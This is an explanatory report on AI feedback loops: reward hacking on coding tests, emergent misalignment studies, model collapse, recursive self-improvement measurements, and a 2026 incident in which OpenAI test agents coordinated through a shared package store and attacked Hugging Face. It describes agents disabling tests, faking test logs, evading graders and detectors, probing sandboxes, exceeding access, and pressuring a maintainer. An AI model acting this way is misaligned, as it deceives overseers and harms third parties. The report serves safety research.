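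The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Filtering this way is common, but a solution that disables the test also passes it, and about 1.2 per cent of those they kept were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned other models on this data and then trained them by reinforcement learning, with most of the reward coming from the same test.

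Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight to reinforcement learning. Several of the others learned to cheat when they first trained on o4-mini's solutions. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3 per cent of problems, nearly always by disabling the test. A smaller model that had learned to cheat on its own changed the target instead. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after training on the same data, so the outcome also depends on the model.

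In this experiment, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter passed these cases on to the next model. The researchers didn't plant the cheats, but they created the loophole by letting the model edit its own test. The loop made cheating more likely rather than teaching a new ability, since most models can probably write a test that always passes.

The maintenance agent's pipeline has the same weakness, because a run that skips human approval can score as well as one that waits for it.

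### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Cheating on a programming test does little harm by itself, but learning to cheat can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding exercises also became misaligned in other ways. They pretended to accept their training, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

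*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used 103 programming problems and made their tests incorrect. The prompt described two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests ran, or writing the expected answers into the code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

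The researchers then tested behaviour unrelated to programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to increase its influence. The researchers combined these results with an automated audit into a score from 0 to 1. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and their misbehaviour began to rise around when they learned to cheat. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

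MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy. The training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, so the model still learns to cheat but doesn't become misaligned more generally. This also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never cheated. However, they report that Golechha and colleagues tried it on other models and found no measurable benefit. Repairing the tests also prevented the problem, because the models had nothing left to exploit.

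Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before this training began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to approve of cheating and defended this view in debate. But after it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had not been trained on the documents. A developer who asked the model only for its views would have thought the treatment had worked.

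In both studies, the experimenters told the model how to cheat, so the results show what can follow from cheating but not how often a model would discover it. Developers' reports suggest that opportunities to cheat are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of training exercises while training one system. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct repair in the project's history.

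In early experiments, Xiaomi's developers noticed that their MiMo models tended to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to repair a program but instead downloaded a newer version to read the repair. The developers added training data on good conduct and had a separate agent look for loopholes until it could find no more. The report does not measure whether the cheating led to wider misbehaviour.

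### Does writing about AI misbehaviour cause more of it?

Training data also contains stories, news and research about AI systems that misbehave. Some researchers fear that a model could learn from these how an AI is expected to act, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its content about AI. The models then answered questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action. One question was whether an AI should make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

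For two of the models, the researchers added invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text and covered the situations in some of the questions but not in others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, as a percentage.

| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
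| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most AI-related content removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Removing AI-related content made the models choose the misaligned action less often, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have some effect. Adding more bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by six points, to 51 per cent, on the questions that the documents covered and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50 per cent of the time, so the rise may partly reflect weaker preferences rather than a preference for misbehaviour.

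The harmful effect also didn't last through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. After it, the model trained on the bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text, though Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The good examples had a more consistent effect. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

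Records of behaviour may shape a model more than descriptions of it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or word fragments) about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked.

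The task was artificial, and the researchers ran most versions of it only once. They also cite OpenAI researchers who found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear in later training, and Anthropic researchers who found that the effects could persist. But if the result on this task carries over to the maintenance agent, a few runs that skip human approval could outweigh many documents telling the model to wait for it.

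None of these measurements isolates the effect of incident records. Anderson expects that future training data will almost certainly include the 2026 case in which OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. He doesn't expect a large effect from one incident, but he thinks repeated incidents could make each generation of models more likely to form such groups. He also warns that filtering might not fully prevent this if a model that has learned about the events writes the training data, since it could pass on traits subliminally. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the incident reports. Tice and colleagues made this comparison only for AI-related text as a whole, which also included science fiction and ordinary discussion of AI.

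## Do these loops build capability or only degrade it?

A system that learns from its own output may get worse and become less able to do harm, in which case the threat would go away on its own. The best evidence for this objection comes from research on model collapse, the progressive degradation of models trained on data that earlier models produced.

### How models collapse

Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on it and repeated the process. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) explains that each model in this procedure learns only from the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval buildings produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

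Rare material disappears first. Suppose one of 100 human-written texts is about a rare disease. A model that learns this frequency perfectly writes about the disease 1 per cent of the time. If its successor is trained on 100 of its texts, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it. After ten generations, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 84 per cent. In the other cases it has usually become more common, so its average frequency over many runs is still 1 per cent.

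Collapse could make a model safer as well as less useful, because dangerous knowledge is often rare. A model that has lost information about unusual diseases may also have lost information about unusual ways to break into a computer.

### Replacing data and keeping it

However, developers usually keep their human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but avoided it when the researchers added the output to that data. This held for models of several sizes and types.

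A model that learns a single number, such as people's average height, shows why. Each generation estimates the average from its data and produces a new sample around that estimate. Let v be the expected squared error of an estimate from one human sample. If each new sample replaces the last, every generation adds an independent error with expected square v, so the expected squared error after t generations is tv.

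If the developer keeps all the samples, the newest is only one of t. Its error moves the estimate by 1/t as much, which adds v/t² to the squared error. The total is

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, find the same limit in a wider family of statistical models. The table gives the error as a multiple of v.

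| Generation | Old data replaced | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

By generation 100, only 1 per cent of the accumulated data is human, but the error is still below the limit. That limit applies only to random errors. If every model errs in the same direction, as with the bias amplification in the previous section, the errors add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The sum reaches only 5.2 after 100 generations, so a loop can stay accurate for a long time while one tendency in it keeps growing.

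### Where the dispute stands

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this reply. It reports that collapse generally persists when human and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result that a synthetic share of 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* tests whether a mixed dataset does worse than an equally large dataset of human examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues test whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next. Both findings can be true. In the table, keeping all the data holds the error at 1.63 after 100 generations. The 99 synthetic samples didn't ruin the estimate, but they didn't improve it either, whereas 100 human samples would have reduced the error to 0.01.

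*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), a position paper, argues that critics have also misread an earlier theorem. The theorem shows that a large enough share of human data prevents collapse, not that collapse is inevitable without it. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that a common fitting method can avoid collapse even as the share of human data approaches zero, if each generation's sample is large enough. They also construct artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly even though all the data is kept.

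So a developer who keeps old data will probably avoid the dramatic decline described in the *Nature* paper. That removes one reason to think the loops are harmless, but it isn't a reason to think they build capability, which requires new information to enter the loop.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier can supply this information. When a model writes a program that fails when run, the failure may be something the model didn't know. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors of a large number, but finding them may take a long time. A model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts can therefore produce a dataset containing only solutions, as long as a verifier can recognise them.

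In an example with invented figures, a model answers programming problems, and its tests pass 90 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. At the start, 20 per cent of its answers are correct and 1 per cent are cheats, which always pass. Each new model reproduces the answers that passed, in the same proportions.

| Round | Correct | Wrong | Cheating | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
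| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 43% |
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 2% | 57% |
| 3 | 82% | 12% | 6% | 83% |
| 10 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 91% |
| 30 | 46% | 0% | 54% | 95% |

The model improves quickly at first, because the tests favour correct answers over wrong ones by three to one. Cheats have only a small advantage over correct answers, so they take over much later. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at that would see steady progress in round 30. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) likewise treats near-term improvement and long-term convergence as separate questions.

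In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues trained models to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and to summarise news articles. On both tasks, training on unselected synthetic data made the models worse, but selecting the data with a verifier prevented this, even when the verifier made mistakes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026) cited evidence that a verified subset of synthetic data can substantially outperform unverified synthetic data, and in some settings even the full human-written dataset.

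The toy model leaves out an important limit: the tests have nothing to select if the AI model never solves a problem. The loop it describes only changes how often the AI model gives answers it could already give. For the loop to go further, the AI model has to meet problems just beyond its present ability and sometimes solve them by combining what it has learned.

### Systems that improve themselves

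Absolute Zero was designed to supply such problems. This self-training method made models less likely to refuse harmful requests in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, but it can also make models more capable. When Zhao and colleagues introduced it in May 2025, their 7-billion-parameter coding model gained an average of 5.0 points in programming tests and 15.2 in mathematics, although it practised only on programming tasks it had invented. The gain in mathematics shows that a skill can carry over from the task a verifier checks to one it doesn't.

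In the same month, Zhang and colleagues published the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that rewrites its own software. The system tests each new version on a benchmark and archives the working ones as starting points for later versions. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying model stayed the same, so the agent improved only its tools and workflow.

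The same loop that produced real improvement also produced versions that gamed their checks. One wrote a fake log of tests it had not run. The researchers then asked the agents to reduce such fabrications, and one scored perfectly by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, is part of a longer loop. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores them. One program it found sped up a calculation used in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which shortened the total training time by 1 per cent. A Gemini model had thus helped to train its successors, but only slightly. If each of 20 generations saved another 1 per cent, training time would fall by about 18 per cent. This adds capability only if the developer uses the saved time for more training or more experiments.

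### Do harmless skills become harmful ones?

All these systems improved at harmless work. Whether that makes them more dangerous depends on how far the skills carry over to harmful work, and the clearest evidence comes from computer security.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown software flaws and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state that Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

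The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment. Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten separate targets.

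One of its discoveries was itself a dangerous combination of nearly harmless parts. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had lacked a check in its code for 27 years, which was usually harmless. Another error nearby could crash the machine, but only under conditions that seemed impossible. Because the check was missing, an attacker could create those conditions by sending a number far outside the normal range. The search that found this flaw took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

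Security work also has good verifiers. A program called AddressSanitizer detects memory errors reliably, so a model can use it to check at once whether it has found one. Carlini and colleagues reported 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found to Firefox's developers, and all of them were real.

Other evaluators have confirmed that the model is unusually capable, but they have not established where the capability came from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier frontier models and found that, when directed and given access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics consider the alarm exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of security benchmarks. The similar results could reflect general progress across companies, which is Anthropic's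 explanation, or both companies training their models on security tasks.

Nobody outside Anthropic can decide between these explanations without seeing the training tasks. The distinction is also blurry, because repairing a memory error and exploiting it begin with the same investigation. Even if some of the training was closer to security work than Anthropic's account suggests, ordinary software repair could still teach much of what an attacker needs.

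Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce ability in every field, because a model needs a source of problems to learn each skill. In computer security, a model can practise on millions of programs and check the results quickly. A coding loop probably contributes much less to biological weapons research, where checking results would require slow laboratory work.

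The Mythos results don't show that a feedback loop produced the skill either. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report states that the company used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, so the model's output may well have helped build later models. But neither document measures how much of any model's security skill came from an earlier model's work.

### AI research as a feedback loop

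The largest loop of this kind is inside AI companies. A model writes code, runs experiments and produces data. Researchers use the results to build a better model, which then does more of the work. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. Some use it for any case where a model's abilities help improve its successors, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth keep accelerating.

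In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but that full self-improvement had not yet arrived. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, examined what this meant for research and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. For example, if research output grows as the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the research. This calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

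METR has since made a more direct measurement. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic reported in August that it didn't believe its models were yet making two years of progress in one. Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks of access to check. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate, which is that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

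METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace of improvement to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

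The estimate depends heavily on the data used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The table shows who produced each figure.

| Measure | Change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, spring 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times | Anthropic, from its own records |
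| Research output per person, from coding agents alone | More than 2 times | Kwa, calculated from the figure above |
| Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Anthropic employees' own estimates, reported by METR |
| Pace of benchmark progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's scores |
| The same pace, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | METR |

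The gap between 12 and 1.9 means that either employees overestimate how much the models help them or something else, such as the computing power for experiments, limits how much of their extra work turns into progress. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't examine this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

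Whether Anthropic has passed its own doubling threshold is now in dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation must be a plausible cause. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment, and she thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In a document for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it might cross it imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public data give a central estimate of 1.9, with an interval that starts at 1.5, so they can't settle the question.

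### Is the research loop self-sustaining?

If a new tool doubles everyone's research speed once and nothing else changes, progress continues at twice the old rate but doesn't keep accelerating. Acceleration continues only if the loop gain is above 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The strength of a loop's feedback is the product of the elasticities along it, such as from model ability to the speed of research and back. In September 2026, their rough calculation suggested that the loops weren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but were getting stronger.

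Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note that METR (2026) published in July. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list possible bottlenecks, such as data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Their calculation doesn't include the November assessment, which appeared after both the paper and the note.

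*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold using a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees the system accelerate.

Suppose the first development cycle raises the pace of research by 10 per cent of its original level. If each later cycle adds 0.8 times as much as the one before, the pace is up by 24 per cent after three cycles. If each adds 1.1 times as much, it is up by 33 per cent. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to reveal such a difference, so its result is compatible with a reproduction number above or below 1.

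Whether a loop keeps building capability also depends on how many new improvements each more capable agent can make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and then has to wait for a taller robot. An early burst of progress may therefore come from easy improvements that no one had found the time to make.

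Another cause may explain part of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people could have invented without help from AI. METR also thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Forecasts differ accordingly. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a more than 60 per cent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. After METR's report, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, within a year. The writer Ramez Naam had expected slower progress in September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's later findings don't directly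 refute him, because they concern another company and mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

OpenAI's own assessment has changed since then. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November the company classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. This is the company's judgement of one model's ability and doesn't measure how strongly that ability feeds back into the next model.

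### When a loop adds harmful capability

A loop adds harmful capability when it has a verifier, room to improve and a task that teaches skills useful for harm. A chess program that learns by playing against itself has a perfect verifier and, at first, plenty of room to improve, but it learns almost nothing that could hurt anyone. Training a model to agree with itself, with no outside check, can reinforce its existing habits without teaching it anything new about the world.

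AI research at the leading companies probably meets all three conditions, at least for computer security. Working code and benchmarks provide the checks, METR found no clear ceiling, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to general progress. But these findings come from separate investigations. METR measured general progress rather than dangerous skills, and Carlini and colleagues didn't trace the dangerous skill they measured to earlier models' work. To connect the findings, a company would have to train otherwise similar models with and without AI-written data and research, then compare how well they attack software.

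The maintenance agent meets the conditions on a smaller scale. Its test suite is a verifier, though the agent can pass the tests by cheating. It has room to improve until it can repair nearly every fault that customers report, and harder faults give it more room. Its skill at locating faults is also useful to an attacker, and the company can't remove that skill without making the agent worse at repairs.

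## Has this already happened?

In July 2026, about 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had asked the agents to attack. They were skilled at finding software flaws and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same month, describes what three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. It made errors, and the researchers couldn't rule out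 that it had misled them. Their count of agents on the board is more reliable because it comes from a simple text search.

### How separate runs came to share a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

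The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software. Agents could see what others had fetched and could create folders that others could see. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents saw the folder and replied in the same way. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

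Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to end up on the board.

An earlier board began in May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By early July, agents had taken control of the store and overloaded it. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed testing the next day. The new board appeared a day later.

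### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers. But they had read a paper about the test and expected a grader to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI hadn't included one.

The agents hoped to find details of the scoring, or records of earlier runs, on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help other agents. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, and the investigators didn't have time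 to check the classifications carefully, so the difference may not mean much.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. The next morning, the same agent extracted internal information from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run commands on them. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines.

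Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

### Were the parts harmless?

The research model doesn't meet the definition of a benign part. It could already break into software, and OpenAI was measuring how well. OpenAI had also trained it to be highly persistent and ran it, like GPT-5.6 Sol, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products.

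For these tests, OpenAI had disabled the safeguards that monitor a model's behaviour, but its ordinary security tools were running and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Anderson's statement that OpenAI had disabled its monitoring systems is true only of those safeguards.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary tests, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. The same model can therefore be fairly safe in one system and dangerous in another. Leveson made a similar point about a valve, which she would not call safe without knowing the plant it was in.

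The message board fits the definition better. The agents didn't have to break into anything to build the first one, in May. OpenAI had given them a shared login so that they could install packages, and the store accepted new files. Each feature was harmless, and together they gave isolated agents a new ability to communicate, but those agents were already dangerous.

### A loop or only imitation?

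Behaviour can spread without a feedback loop, as when hundreds of agents read one post and copy it. Much of the rush to join the attack looks like this. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The share taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed that Hugging Face's servers would reveal their files, and a single announcement could have caused that rise.

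Anderson cites an agent whose reasoning for continuing was that its peers were doing it. He adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have needed little persuasion.

The research on the scorer was a real loop in which the board's contents led to experiments and the results went back onto the board. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't normally see how the scorer works. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would post to the board when the scorer ran. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets tried this. A coordinating agent read their results on the board and assigned others to recruit more volunteers. On 11 July, one of the programs sent back the beginning of the command that starts the scorer, and later agents used it to aim their own programs more precisely.

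It is unknown whether the loop gain was above 1. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. In the next three hours, the number of agents rose to 76, but they posted only 765 messages. Activity later increased greatly, partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. To estimate the gain, the investigators would have to work out how many new messages each message caused.

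The stored material also outlasted the agents that had written it. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store without repeating the original break-in. The earlier agents' output had given the later ones a new capability, much as a saved tool does in the maintenance agent's library.

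### Could one agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The scorer research is the best example, because an agent that has submitted its answer can't use what it learns afterwards. Some experiments also required a volunteer to risk its own task. In one, an agent tried to force its sandbox to reset and never returned. A lone agent couldn't have learned from that failure, but the others in the group did and warned against repeating the attempt.

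The agents also built a tool that made their records show one command while they ran another. About 7 per cent of the agents in the investigators' data used such methods, though only in small tests. During the period under investigation, the group never found a general way to pass the test. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The evidence that the attack itself relied on a group capability is weaker. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent found the credentials and the way to read the servers' files, while another was the first to run commands. Agents also sent their requests through an outside computer that other agents had broken into two days earlier. But OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to one instance of the research model, although its timeline includes separate runs that reused shared credentials. If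 one instance did most of the work, the others may mainly have made the attack faster and broader.

A fair test would give the same model the same total budget with no way to communicate. Outside researchers can't run it, because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

### Did training play a part?

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also became more common. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, so training reinforced it. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but found a way to copy the original, and it received a reward for the copy.

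OpenAI believes the communication grew out of legitimate training. The company trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official collaboration tool. The models apparently carried this habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off.

This is a retraining loop, because the agents' behaviour helped determine what the model learned. The loop may also explain why erasing the board on 6 July had little effect. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the earlier board was available. The habit may therefore no longer have depended on any stored note, just as the maintenance agent's shortcut didn't after fine-tuning.

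There is some evidence against this explanation. The agent that founded the main July board seems to have worked out the method itself. It discovered that it could create folders, tested what they could do, and took seven hours to post its first message. OpenAI's review also lacks a comparison with a similar model trained without a shared channel, and Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate training.

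The training came before the attack and mainly changed what the model tended to do. Neither report shows that the July messages helped train a later model. OpenAI stopped training the research model and its derivatives on 25 July.

### Similar behaviour elsewhere

The UK's AISI reported a related case in August 2026, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anderson writes that instances of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. They also used GitHub accounts that agents in other runs had created. During the same testing, the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

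These were also security tests of a model with strong hacking skills, so the parts weren't harmless here either. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in OpenAI's case, but it shows that agents from more than one developer will use channels nobody intended them to have.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) mention another OpenAI case in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. A reconstruction of a public wiki's edit history found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The posts included answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board.

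Wu and colleagues also looked for accidental channels in publicly available software for testing agents. In mini-SWE-agent's default setup, two supposedly separate environments shared a network, and one could read data from the other. Another program, Harbor, blocked the same attempt. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so they showed that a path existed but not that an agent would find it.

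### What agents do with an inherited plan

It is hard to tell from incidents like these whether an idea spread between agents or many agents had it independently. Wu and colleagues isolated one step by testing whether an agent continues an unsafe plan that another agent has started. Their test, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, medical privacy and refunds. In each, the agent has four tools: two inspect the case, one performs a prohibited action, and one resolves the case safely. A log that the agent can't alter records its actions.

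Each model faced every scenario in three versions. In the first, it received an ordinary task. In the second, a user directly asked for the prohibited action. In the third, it inherited a record in which an earlier agent had accepted the harmful request and inspected the case, and was about to act. The only new instruction was "Continue". A Qwen model with weakened refusals had written these records. The table shows how often each model carried out the prohibited action, as a percentage.

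| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

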